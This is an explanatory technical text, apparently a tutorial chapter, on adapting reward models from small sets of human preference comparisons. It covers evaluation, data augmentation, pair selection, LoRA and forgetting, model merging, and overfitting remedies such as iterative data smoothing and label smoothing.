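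A developer can compare the adapted model with the general one more precisely by testing both on the same pairs. Suppose the general model scores 71% and the adapted model 74%. If she tested them on separate sets of 1,000 pairs each, the difference would be 3 points, plus or minus 3.9, which is compatible with no improvement.

Suppose she instead tested both models on the same 1,000 pairs. Because the models share an origin, they will mostly get the same pairs right, and those pairs don't affect the difference in accuracy. If only the adapted model is right on 55 pairs and only the general model is right on 25, the difference is still 3 points, but the margin of error falls to 1.7 points, so she has decent evidence of an improvement.

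### Why to split by prompt

Labellers often rank several responses to a prompt at once, because it is quicker than judging pairs separately. *EditScore*'s labellers ranked five images at a time, and the team then split each ranking into pairs. A full ranking of five responses gives ten pairs.

If a developer shuffles all her pairs and sets some aside for testing, pairs from the same ranking will end up in both the training and test sets. The training set might include A beating B and B beating C, while the test set includes the pair A and C. A model that has memorised high scores for A and low scores for C will get this pair right, so her test will overstate how well the model handles new prompts.

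The remedy is to put each prompt, with all its responses, in either the training set or the test set. Lv's team split their data this way, using 80% of the questions for training and 10% each for validation and testing, and made sure every topic appeared in all three sets. Reworded versions of a prompt should also go in the same set. The validation set is for decisions such as when to stop training, so the test set stays untouched until the end.

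Pairs that share a prompt also make the interval above too narrow, because ten pairs from one ranking carry less information than ten independent pairs. A simple correction is to resample whole prompts at random many times, recompute the accuracy each time, and use the spread of the results to set the interval.

### Getting more training data from the same labels

After setting aside the test set, a developer may have only about a thousand comparisons left for training. Several methods can add to this data, but what each one adds may not contain any new evidence about what people prefer.

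Asking labellers how much better the winner is adds useful evidence with little extra work. *HelpSteer2-Preference* had labellers mark the winner as slightly better, better or much better, and multiplied the loss for each pair by 1, 2 or 3 accordingly. A reward model trained this way scored 92.7% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for one trained on the same pairs with the ordinary loss.

**Synthetic pairs in latent space.** Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create extra comparison pairs without generating any text. Their method, LENS, starts from 1,000 comparisons and takes a language model's internal representation of each response, a long list of numbers. It then trains a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses each list to 16 numbers and reconstructs the original from them. An extra term in the loss pushes preferred and rejected responses apart in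 the compressed space. LENS creates new examples by adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers and decoding the result. It treats every variant of a preferred response as better than every variant of the rejected one.

To test the resulting reward models, the researchers used each one to choose the best of 16 responses per prompt (best-of-n sampling), then scored the chosen response with a separate gold reward model. On HH-RLHF, the average gold score rose from 1.43 with the original 1,000 pairs to 2.20 when LENS expanded the set to eight times that size. The best alternative, in which a language model wrote new responses and a trained reward model labelled them, reached 1.93 at the same size. LENS also generated the data 18 times faster.

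A theorem in the same paper shows that the gap in true reward between two synthetic responses is at least the gap between the originals, minus error terms that grow with the noise and the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If those errors are small, every synthetic pair has the same ordering as the pair it came from. The synthetic labels therefore come from the existing human judgements and the assumption that responses with similar representations deserve similar rankings. This assumption helps a small network avoid overfitting to 1,000 examples.

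The size of the gain depends on the form of the assumption. Adding noise directly to the representations, without the autoencoder, raised the score only from 1.43 to 1.46. The method also copies any wrong label. Real comparisons are much more useful than synthetic ones. With only 100 original pairs, LENS raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, still far below the 1.43 that 1,000 real pairs gave on their own.

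**Sampled reasoning.** *GFRIEND* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) expands the data for a generative reward model. For each of 3,000 labelled comparisons, a language model writes several judgements with reasoning, without seeing which response people preferred. The method then grades each judgement by whether its verdict matches the human label and by the model's confidence, measured by perplexity (how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it). The four grades range from confident and correct to confident and wrong.

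Every correct judgement is then paired with every incorrect one, so a comparison with two correct and three incorrect judgements gives six training pairs. The model trains on these pairs with a version of the DPO loss that gives more weight to pairs whose grades are further apart.

GFRIEND's reported gains are large. With 3,000 comparisons, its model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, while a scalar reward model trained on the same data scored 61.2%. On a medical dataset, the scores were 83% and 68%. However, the scalar model scored only 46.7% and 44.2% on two other tests, which is worse than guessing. Its training was probably flawed, so the comparison probably overstates GFRIEND's advantage. The medical test had only 500 items, so GFRIEND's 2-point lead over GPT-4o there is too small to mean much.

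The six training pairs in the example all depend on one human label. The model supplies the reasoning, and a judgement that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason still counts as correct. The grades measure the model's confidence, which may have little to do with how strongly people preferred the winner. The method does make good use of the label by giving extra weight to cases where it contradicts the model's confident judgement. However, a mistaken label can cause the same contradiction and receive the same extra weight.

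### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer can also try to spend her labelling budget on the most informative pairs. This adds new human judgements, but it is an open question which pairs to choose.

Statistical theory gives one answer. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat the last layer of a reward model as a simple linear model. If x_a and x_b are the features this layer receives for two responses, and p is the predicted probability that a wins, the information gained from labelling the pair is

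p(1 − p) × (x_a − x_b)(x_a − x_b)ᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when the model is 95% sure of the winner, so it gives a near-tie about five times as much weight. The other factor is a matrix that records how the two responses differ. Their preferred method, D-optimal design, chooses the batch of pairs whose summed matrix has the largest determinant, which favours near-ties that differ from one another in many ways. It beat six other selection rules in tests with three language models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also recommends near-ties, because they are the most ambiguous.

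Melikidze and colleagues found nearly the opposite. For each prompt, they collected responses from 30 language models, predicted each response's quality and the uncertainty of that prediction, and had a large language model judge the pair each method selected. They then trained a reward model on each dataset, and separately trained a policy on it with DPO. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the starting model.

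| Pair selected for each prompt | Reward model, on RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two responses that both look strong | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| One that looks strong and one that looks weak | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 33.9 | 12.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs was no better for the reward model than choosing at random by the team's standard, which treats differences below 2 points on RewardBench 2 as noise. Choosing pairs with a large gap was clearly better. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs also beat policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Selection reduced the amount of data needed much less for reward models, which took about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the original full dataset.

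The labels may explain the disagreement. The theory behind near-ties assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and Shen's team used gold reward models as annotators, which may label close pairs more consistently than people do. Human labels are noisier on close pairs, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. The candidates also differed. Shen's team chose among ten responses per prompt, whereas a pool of 30 models of very different sizes offers many more pairs with a large gap.

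Neither result used human labels for the selected pairs. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested selection with labels from crowd workers on simulated control tasks, and none of the selection methods beat random choice. However, every method fitted those labels poorly, so the labels may have been too noisy for selection to help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that, for policies trained with DPO on AI labels, selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and made each training cycle about 20 times slower. For a developer with a modest budget, a random sample of varied prompts is a reasonable default. The test set should be random in any case, because accuracy measured on selected pairs applies only to pairs of that kind.

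Another approach is to have a language model label every pair and people correct some of the labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on the AI labels, then computes its margins on the same pairs. The method keeps an AI label if the margin strongly favours it, flips the label if the margin strongly favours the other response, and sends some of the doubtful pairs in between to people. The cycle then repeats. On HH-RLHF and a summarisation dataset, this matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels.

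Most of the final labels therefore still come from a language model. High agreement between AI labellers is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because models can share the same mistakes. In *TaP*, AI labellers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. The risk is greatest when a task has unusual standards. If the labelling model confidently applies the wrong standard, the reward model trained on its labels will reproduce its judgments, and those pairs will never reach a person. Xu's team guards against this by having people check a small sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs that is fewer than ten, so a developer with an unusual task would be wise to check many more.

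## Updating the reward model without losing its general judgement

After collecting and splitting her comparisons, the developer has to choose how to train the reward model on them. She wants it to learn the new task's standard while keeping its general ability to judge responses, because the policy will produce many responses unlike any in her comparisons.

### All the weights, the scoring head or a low-rank update

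The simplest option is full fine-tuning, which trains every weight in the network. This gives the model the most freedom to learn the task, but it can also do the most damage to the general judgement the model already had. Full fine-tuning also needs a lot of memory, and the developer has to store a complete extra model for each task.

At the other extreme, she can freeze the network and train only the scoring head, the small layer that turns the network's last internal state into a score. If that state is a list h of 4,096 numbers, the head is a list w of 4,096 weights, and the score is w · h, the sum of their products. The margin between two responses is then

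margin = w · (h_a − h_b)

Training the head with the Bradley–Terry loss is therefore logistic regression on the differences between internal states, which is fast and well understood. But the head can only reweight what the frozen network already computes. If h does not distinguish a faithful summary from a subtly wrong one, no choice of w will separate them.

Training only the head works best when the network's features suit it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) trains a network to produce features that can be weighted differently to represent many people's tastes. Fitting the weights for a new person then takes only a few dozen ranked pairs.

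Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular middle course. One layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, A and B:

output = Wx + (α / r) BAx

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank r of 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, so the developer trains about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many. A reduces the input to 16 numbers, B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output, and the constant α scales that change. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the general model.

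The developer can store A and B as a small file for each task and remove them to get the general model back.

### Why a reward model forgets

The loss for a comparison depends only on the scores of the two responses being compared. Training changes the weights to widen the margin between those scores, but the same weights produce the score of every other response, and the loss doesn't constrain how those other scores change.

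Suppose the shorter summary wins in most of a developer's 1,000 comparisons. The reward model can fit this data by learning that good summaries are short, or by learning that any short text is good. The second rule would give a high score to a two-word summary that leaves out everything important, which the original reward model would probably have scored low. Reinforcement learning is quite likely to find such a summary.

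Even after the reward model ranks every pair correctly, widening the margin between the two scores still lowers the loss a little. The weights therefore keep changing for as long as training runs, which is one reason the number of epochs matters.

Held-out comparisons from the same task may not reveal a loss of general judgement, because they cover the same narrow range of cases as the training set. A developer can check for this loss by measuring the reward model's accuracy on held-out general comparisons before and after adaptation.

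*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from robotics, where a reward model scores a robot's movements and the comparisons are between short clips. The reward model had already learned to reward a simulated arm for closing a drawer. The researchers then fine-tuned all its weights on 200 comparisons that favoured approaching from the right. The fine-tuned model gave high rewards to only a narrow range of the arm's possible positions and movements. A policy trained on it learned to avoid the left side, but sometimes failed to close the drawer as a result. The researchers call this catastrophic reward forgetting.

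### From a forgetful reward model to a worse policy

Marta and colleagues also trained policies, so their experiments show how forgetting harms behaviour as well as preference accuracy. In each of six simulated tasks, a reward model pretrained on the original task had to learn an extra style preference, such as keeping the arm on the right, using 20 to 400 comparisons.

The FLoRA paper compares four ways of updating a pretrained reward model with new comparisons. The first, FLoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a rank-16 update. The second is full fine-tuning. The third is SURF, an earlier method that creates extra training pairs by cropping clips and by labelling new pairs where the reward model is already confident. The fourth, co-training, mixes the new comparisons with the original ones, so it requires access to the old data.

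The table shows results for two of the tasks. Each cell gives the policy's return (its total reward) on the original task, then its return for style. Higher is better for both, and the best possible style return is zero.

| Task and number of comparisons | Low-rank update | Full fine-tuning | SURF | Co-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-Press, 200 | 1,044 / −13 | 210 / −22 | 738 / −21 | 1,035 / −4.9 |
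| Button-Press, 400 | 1,825 / −4.4 | 1,290 / −7.4 | 1,941 / −13.4 | 1,638 / −11.9 |
| Drawer-Close, 200 | 3,576 / −94 | 2,971 / −18 | 3,506 / −126 | 2,432 / −29 |
| Drawer-Close, 400 | 4,622 / −3.9 | 3,412 / −10.7 | 4,203 / −1.0 | 3,663 / −3.0 |

With 200 comparisons on Button-Press, full fine-tuning did worse than the low-rank update on both the original task and style, perhaps because an arm that no longer reaches for the button has little chance to show good style. The low-rank update beat full fine-tuning on the original task in all 12 combinations of six tasks and two set sizes.

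The results for style are less consistent. The low-rank update beat full fine-tuning in eight of the 12 cases but did clearly worse on Drawer-Close with 200 comparisons, where it scored −94 against −18. It had kept more of the original task and learned less of the new preference. With 400 comparisons it did better on both. A larger value of the constant α gave more style and less of the original task, so α offers some control over this trade-off.

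Each figure is an average over only five training runs, and the runs varied a lot. The low-rank result of 1,044, for example, has a spread of ±449.

The researchers also tested policies on two real robots. One was a four-legged Spot, which had to follow a person around a room while staying on one side of them. The team adapted the reward model with 100 comparisons, trained the policies in simulation and ran each one 20 times on the robot. A run succeeded if the robot got within half a metre of its target position. The policy from the low-rank update succeeded in 65% of runs, and the policy from full fine-tuning succeeded in 10%.

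This gap overstates the difference between the two policies. Their average distances from the target were almost the same, at 0.59 and 0.61 metres, so the fully fine-tuned policy must usually have stopped just outside the limit. SURF had the highest success rate, 75%, but that is only two more successful runs than the low-rank policy, and its failures were worse. Its average distance was 1.13 metres, and the robot's built-in collision avoidance activated in 40% of its runs, compared with 10% for the low-rank policy.

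A program, rather than users, labelled these comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. In simulation, it gave the wrong answer about 10% of the time. For the real-robot tasks, the researchers also tried labelling the comparisons themselves and saw no difference. Still, random errors are easier to learn from than the errors that human labellers share.

The networks were also tiny compared with language models. Their hidden layers have 256 units, so a rank-16 update trains one-eighth as many weights as a 256 by 256 layer contains. In a large language model, the fraction would be under 1%. The experiment is good evidence that forgetting in a reward model can ruin a policy, but developers can't use it to choose a rank for text.

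### Low rank does not guarantee good memory

A low-rank update can still change a model a lot, because the rank limits how many directions the change can take in each layer but not how large it is in those directions.

How much LoRA reduces forgetting varies between experiments, all of which used language models or text classifiers rather than reward models. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on a series of classification tasks. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. Full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, because LoRA had learned the tasks less well.

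*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found the opposite when training a language model on Brazil's clinical guidelines. LoRA lost more general ability than full fine-tuning did, with the largest gap on a test of following instructions. The paper suggests that this happens because LoRA can add strong new directions to the weights that are nearly unrelated to the original ones and interfere with other tasks. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a rank-8 update trained for nine epochs also did more damage on two programming tests than full fine-tuning did.

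These studies differ in model, task and length of training, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a reward model. LoRA is a sensible default for a small comparison set, but a developer should still run the before-and-after test. She can also restrain the update further by penalizing changes to the LoRA weights that matter most to the model's earlier training, as *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) does.

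### General training first, then the domain

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the whole sequence on text in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*. They had ChatGPT answer about 13,000 questions in four roles, each standing for a domain: a researcher for academic work, a corporate manager for business, a talk-show host for entertainment, and a poet for literature and art. In each domain, the matching role's answer counted as better than the other answers to the same question.

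The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 91,000 general comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness, then fine-tuned a copy for each domain. The copies averaged 83.1% accuracy across the domains, compared with 77.9% for models that skipped the general training. But each copy's accuracy on the general comparisons fell as it learned its domain.

To slow this decline, Cheng and colleagues added an imitation loss, the same language-modelling loss on preferred responses that Askell's team had used in pretraining:

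loss = preference loss + μ × imitation loss

With μ set to 0.1, the models kept much more of their general accuracy, and average domain accuracy barely changed, at 82.9%. Domain accuracy fell significantly when μ was set to 1. The imitation loss may help because it makes the network keep internal states that are good for predicting text, which limits how much training on the new comparisons can change them.

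The starting model also mattered. A general model trained on two additional datasets forgot less but was about a point less accurate on the domains. A model built on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA already fine-tuned to follow instructions, forgot faster and reached only 80.4% accuracy on the domains.

The labels make these results easier to achieve than they would be on most real tasks, because telling a poet's answer from a manager's mostly requires recognizing style, while a developer usually needs to distinguish between two answers written in the same style. The team also measured only preference accuracy and did not train policies.

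### Going back to the start for each round

Developers often collect comparisons in rounds, because each new version of the policy produces new kinds of responses. If they keep training the same reward model after every round, small losses of general judgement can build up.

*Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) avoids this in robotics by returning the reward model to its pretrained weights whenever new comparisons arrive, then fitting it again to all the comparisons collected so far. The reward model is therefore never more than one round of fine-tuning away from its pretrained state.

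They also choose pretrained weights that are easy to adapt. Ordinary pretraining looks for weights θ that do well on earlier tasks. Their method, a form of meta-learning, looks for weights that do well after one step of fine-tuning on each task:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(θ − η∇L(θ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ)

Dᵢ is the set of comparisons from earlier task i, L is the preference loss, and η is the step size. The expression inside the outer L gives the weights that one step of fine-tuning would produce.

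After pretraining on ten simulated manipulation tasks, the method achieved near-perfect success on almost all of six new ones. It used one-twentieth of the comparisons needed by PEBBLE, an earlier method that uses no data from previous tasks. A version that started from the pretrained weights but never reset to them did worse. That version also used a different fine-tuning procedure, so the reset may not explain the whole difference.

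Hejna and Sadigh also tested the method with human labellers, who often could not tell apart the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most. This problem had not shown up with simulated labels, and they dealt with it by letting users skip a pair. With human labels, their method learned to close a window and PEBBLE did not. But on a door-closing task, the pretrained model seems to have hindered the robot. It rewarded the arm for grasping the handle first, when slamming into the door would have worked.

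The benefit of staying close to the pretrained weights therefore depends on how similar the new task is to the old ones. The researchers expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better for a task very different from anything in pretraining.

### Gains on one dataset that fail on another

An adapted reward model may score well on held-out comparisons but still have learned something narrower than the developer intended. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality.

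An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's human labels scored 79.3% on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons but 61.0% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Some of that drop is because the HH-RLHF test is harder. Even a model trained on HH-RLHF's own comparisons scored only 72.6% on it. The remaining drop of about 12 points comes from the change of dataset.

Both datasets are about helpfulness, but they differ in several ways. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens and HH-RLHF's average 56, and their annotators followed different procedures. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. A developer faces the same risk whatever the cause, because her policy's responses may also differ from her comparisons in length, style and subject at once.

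Reward models that scored higher on the dataset they were trained on did not always score higher on other datasets. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 beat a 1.7-billion-parameter one by 3.5 points on HelpSteer3 but scored a point lower on HH-RLHF.

Because these models started as ordinary chat models, the drop shows how narrowly a reward model can learn from one dataset, not how much general preference training the models lost. Broad earlier training probably reduces this risk, but fine-tuning on one task still encourages narrow learning.

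Le and colleagues also compared several ways to limit the loss of general judgement. In these experiments, a smaller reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Every run used LoRA, at rank 16 unless otherwise noted in the table. The table shows per cent accuracy for the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3. UltraFeedback is a third helpfulness dataset, with labels from GPT-4.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
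|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Rank 8 | 75.5 | 55.8 | 70.0 |
| Shrink the finished update by a quarter | 75.4 | 57.1 | 69.2 |
| Stop training early | 76.5 | 56.8 | 70.2 |
| Penalise changes to the weights | 76.7 | 57.1 | 72.9 |
| Penalise changes to internal states | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

Every method improved accuracy on the two unfamiliar datasets, and halving the rank helped least on HH-RLHF. The last row is the researchers' own method, ANCHOR. During training it runs a frozen copy of the starting model on the same responses and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

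loss = preference loss + λ × average squared change in internal states

This differs from penalising changes to the weights because weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on the internal states. The extra pass through the frozen copy lengthened training by about 14%.

The penalty has to be weak. The best λ was 0.0001, and stronger penalties lowered accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data because they kept the model from learning the task properly. ANCHOR also failed in one case, where it lowered the HH-RLHF accuracy of a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 from 59.4% to 56.8%. Preserving the model's earlier knowledge won't reconcile the preferences of annotator groups that want different things.

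The researchers had the Llama reward models pick the best of four responses. On average, models trained with ANCHOR picked the right one 2.2 percentage points more often than models trained with no extra protection. The researchers did not train policies by reinforcement learning.

### Adding knowledge by merging models

A general reward model may prefer correct mathematics but still miss an algebra mistake because it doesn't know the subject well enough. Collecting comparisons from experts is an expensive way to fix this when someone has already trained a language model that is good at algebra.

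Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, borrow the knowledge by averaging the two models' weights:

merged weights = 0.35 × domain model + 0.65 × reward model

The scoring head comes unchanged from the reward model. Both models must start from the same pretrained model, which was the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 in most of the experiments. Otherwise, weights in matching positions would have unrelated functions, and averaging them would be meaningless.

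Merging with MAmmoTH, a language model trained on mathematics, raised the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics questions from 68.2% to 85.2%. In best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picked one of 16 answers to each school mathematics problem, the share of correct picks rose from 35.3% to 40.5%. Merging with a programming model raised accuracy on code comparisons from 78.9% to 84.3%, but it did not improve the programs that the reward model picked. Lin and colleagues suggest that too few of the 16 programs were correct for better picking to matter.

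Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons and on safety fell by one to three points. The starting model was already below 50% on both, so these small drops are weak evidence of how merging would affect a stronger reward model.

Merging still needs a few comparisons, because the developer has to choose the value 0.35. The researchers tested whether training on those comparisons instead would work better. Fine-tuning on a small set of mathematics comparisons raised accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics questions only from 68.2% to 68.7%, and did not improve best-of-16 selection.

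The result is good for a method that takes so little work, but merging suits tasks where the reward model lacks knowledge. A mathematics model can help a reward model spot errors, but it has no information about whether a particular developer's users want full working or just the answer. The developer would still need human comparisons to learn that. The team did not run reinforcement learning against the merged models.

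### Adapting through the prompt

A developer can avoid forgetting altogether by putting her comparisons in the reward model's prompt instead of changing its weights. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that this can fail for people with unfamiliar preferences when the comparisons record only which response won. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same known features, and that the reward model is a single layer of simplified, linear attention.

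Such a layer can only summarise the examples as an average. For each comparison it takes the difference d between the two responses' features and multiplies it by +1 or −1, depending on which response won. If θ holds the person's true feature weights, then with unlimited examples the average approaches

E[tanh(½ d · θ) d]

where E means the average over all comparisons. The layer multiplies this result by a fixed matrix to estimate θ. But tanh is a curve that flattens out for strong preferences, and no single matrix can undo the curve for every possible person. The layer will therefore give some people's choices the wrong probabilities.

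This limit seems to come from the layer more than from the labels. Under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, logistic regression on enough varied comparisons would recover θ, because how often a person picks the lower-scoring response indicates how strong the preference is. So the theorem does not show that training weights on ordinary comparisons is a mistake, or settle whether a deeper network could learn to do the same from a prompt.

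In the paper's simulation, GPT-2, a deeper network with 124 million parameters, predicted 92.5% of choices correctly for people like those in its training data but only 69.4% for a new kind of person. Adding the time each simulated person took to decide raised accuracy on the new kind of person to 87.5%, because quick decisions tend to signal strong preferences. In real data from 42 people choosing between foods, decision times raised accuracy on new people from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples in the prompt. Decision times would probably be less informative for long written responses, since labellers spend most of their time reading.

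## Overfitting to a small set of comparisons

A reward model can keep its general judgement and still overfit the comparisons it is trained on. A large network has enough weights to fit every label in a set of a thousand comparisons, including the wrong ones. Once it fits them all, further training mostly makes its predictions more confident, whether or not the evidence justifies it.

### Margins that grow without limit

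The scoring head alone has enough weights to overfit. In the earlier example it has 4,096 weights, and 1,000 comparisons put only 1,000 conditions on them, so there is almost always a setting of the weights that scores the preferred response higher in every pair. Doubling those weights doubles every margin. If a pair's margin goes from 3 to 6, its loss falls from 0.049 to 0.002. Doubling the weights again lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimize it. A low-rank update can also overfit, because even one layer's update can have more than 100,000 weights.

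A small example shows the harm this can do. Imagine a reward model that simply stores one score for each response. Labellers compared response A with response B 100 times and preferred A in 60 cases. They compared response C with B only once, and preferred C. Minimising the loss completely, which statisticians call maximum likelihood, makes each predicted probability equal to the observed share of wins:

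A's margin over B = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

C's margin over B = log(1 / 0) = ∞

A policy trained against these scores would learn to produce C every time, on the evidence of one choice by one labeller.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, prove that such accidents can happen in a dataset of any size. In their example, the first of three responses has a true score of 1 and the other two have true scores of 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the second, and on average only one is between the first and the third. The third response has at least a 36% chance of appearing in exactly one comparison, and about a 27% chance of winning it. So in at least 9% of datasets, maximum likelihood scores the third response infinitely higher than the first. The loss on new comparisons is then unbounded, and a policy that follows the scores picks the third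 response over the first. As the number of rarely compared responses grows, the probability that at least one of them gets an infinite lead by luck approaches 1.

Collecting more comparisons solves this only if they also cover the rare responses. For a fixed way of choosing pairs, maximum likelihood converges to the true scores as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. But the theorem concerns datasets that grow while some responses remain almost untested.

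A neural reward model is less extreme than this table of scores because it computes every score with the same weights, so evidence about one response also changes the scores of similar responses. If C resembles other responses that lost, their losses will pull its score down. This sharing is essential because labellers see each pair only once in most real datasets, and a table of separate scores would learn almost nothing from them. But the sharing is weak for anything unusual. If only one response in the training set contains a table, and it won, the reward model may learn from that single case that tables in responses are very good.

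### Why stopping early helps

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the margins have had time to grow. Suppose A, B and C start with equal scores. The model then predicts a probability of one half for every pair, so every comparison has the same slope. In the first step of gradient descent, each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same small amount. The change in each score is therefore proportional to its wins minus its losses:

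A: 60 − 40 = +20

C: 1 − 0 = +1

B: 40 − 60 − 1 = −21

Now A ranks first. C's single win can move its score by only one unit, whereas A has had 100 chances to build a lead. Zhu and colleagues prove this rule for any number of responses and suggest that it explains why training for only one or two epochs works well. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

Wins minus losses is a crude way to rank responses, however. A response that won all 15 of its comparisons would score +15 and rank below A, although its record is much better. B, which won 40 of its 101 comparisons, ranks far below a response that lost its only one. Training for only one step limits the damage from thin evidence, but it does so by making little use of any evidence, even when there is plenty. A developer who has paid for her comparisons would like to train for longer without letting C dominate.

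### Softening the labels as training goes on

Zhu's team proposes a method, also called iterative data smoothing, that changes the labels during training. Each label starts as 1 if the first response in the pair won and 0 if it lost. After each epoch, the algorithm moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability

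The next epoch trains on the new labels. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly they change.

After one epoch, the model might give C a 0.55 probability of beating B in the comparison that C won. With β at 0.7, the value in the researchers' language-model experiments, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.55, or 0.685. Fitting a label of 1 exactly would require an infinite margin, but fitting 0.685 requires a margin of only 0.78.

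The labels for A and B soften too. If the model has already learned that A wins 60% of the time, the 60 labels of 1 fall to 0.72 and the 40 labels of 0 rise to 0.42. But their average is still 0.6, so A's margin doesn't change.

The outcome depends on whether the scores or the labels change faster. The gradient on a pair's scores is about 100 times as large with 100 comparisons as with one, while all labels soften at the same rate. A well-chosen β makes the labels change more slowly than the scores of the frequently compared pair but faster than those of the rarely compared one. The model then learns the margin between A and B before their labels have changed much, and C's label softens before its score has moved far. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for a single pair. With enough comparisons, the predicted probability comes close to the observed share of wins while the labels are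 still near their original values, but with few, the margin stays close to its initial value.

The analysis starts from equal scores, whereas an adapted reward model would start from the general model's scores, so the labels would soften towards the general model's predictions. That seems a sensible default for a response with little new evidence, but the adapted model could learn a standard more slowly if the general model gets it wrong.

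For a pair whose labels disagree, such as A and B, the researchers' equations have only one resting point, where both responses score the same. Training therefore passes through a good estimate of the margin without settling there, which would make stopping in time important here as well. The researchers designed a second version of the method that has the true scores as a resting point, but in preliminary tests it worked less well and overfitted.

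### Experiments with softened labels

Zhu's team first tested iterative data smoothing on simulated problems with 10 or 20 possible responses and only 60 comparisons. The loss on new comparisons eventually rose with ordinary training and with a cautious alternative that lowers the score of any response with few comparisons. With iterative data smoothing, it fell until training converged. When the researchers loosened the limit on how far the policy could move, only the policy trained with softened labels reached the best available reward. However, they ran only one random seed, and results in such small problems depend heavily on which comparisons are sampled.

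The language-model experiments used prompts and responses from HH-RLHF. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold reward and supplied the labels for training smaller reward models, with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with softened labels kept falling steadily.

They then trained a policy against the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss. The gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps of policy training with the ordinary reward models, but kept rising with those trained on softened labels. This is a fairly strong comparison because the ordinary models already had the benefit of early stopping.

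On a second dataset of summaries, ordinary training did much less visible harm. The two kinds of reward model differed only slightly in loss and accuracy, but the policies trained against them still differed considerably in gold reward.

These results are encouraging, but the setting was easy. The policy had only 125 million parameters, and the labels came from a model that follows the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, so all the noise in them was random. Softened labels would not correct a bias that labellers share, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that biased data, as well as random variation, may contribute to overfitting.

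### Label smoothing

An older technique, label smoothing, softens every label by the same fixed amount from the start. The winner gets a label of 1 − ε instead of 1, and the loser gets ε instead of 0. With d for the preferred response's margin, the loss for one comparison becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log sigmoid(d) − ε log sigmoid(−d)

The log of sigmoid(−d) equals the log of sigmoid(d) minus d. Substituting that and collecting terms gives the form that Wang and colleagues derive for GRAM:

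loss = −log sigmoid(d) + εd

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The second is a charge that rises in proportion to the margin. As the margin grows, the saving from the first term shrinks towards nothing while the charge keeps rising, so beyond some point a wider margin raises the loss. The slope is zero where sigmoid(d) = 1 − ε, which means the best margin is

d = log((1 − ε) / ε)

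With ε at 0.1, this is log 9, or about 2.2. The derivation holds for scalar and generative reward models alike.

Smoothing at this level reduces C's lead over B from infinity to 2.2. It also reduces A's lead over B to 0.32, because the average label for A against B is now 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. C still ranks first, and would for any ε below one half, because its average label would still be higher than A's.

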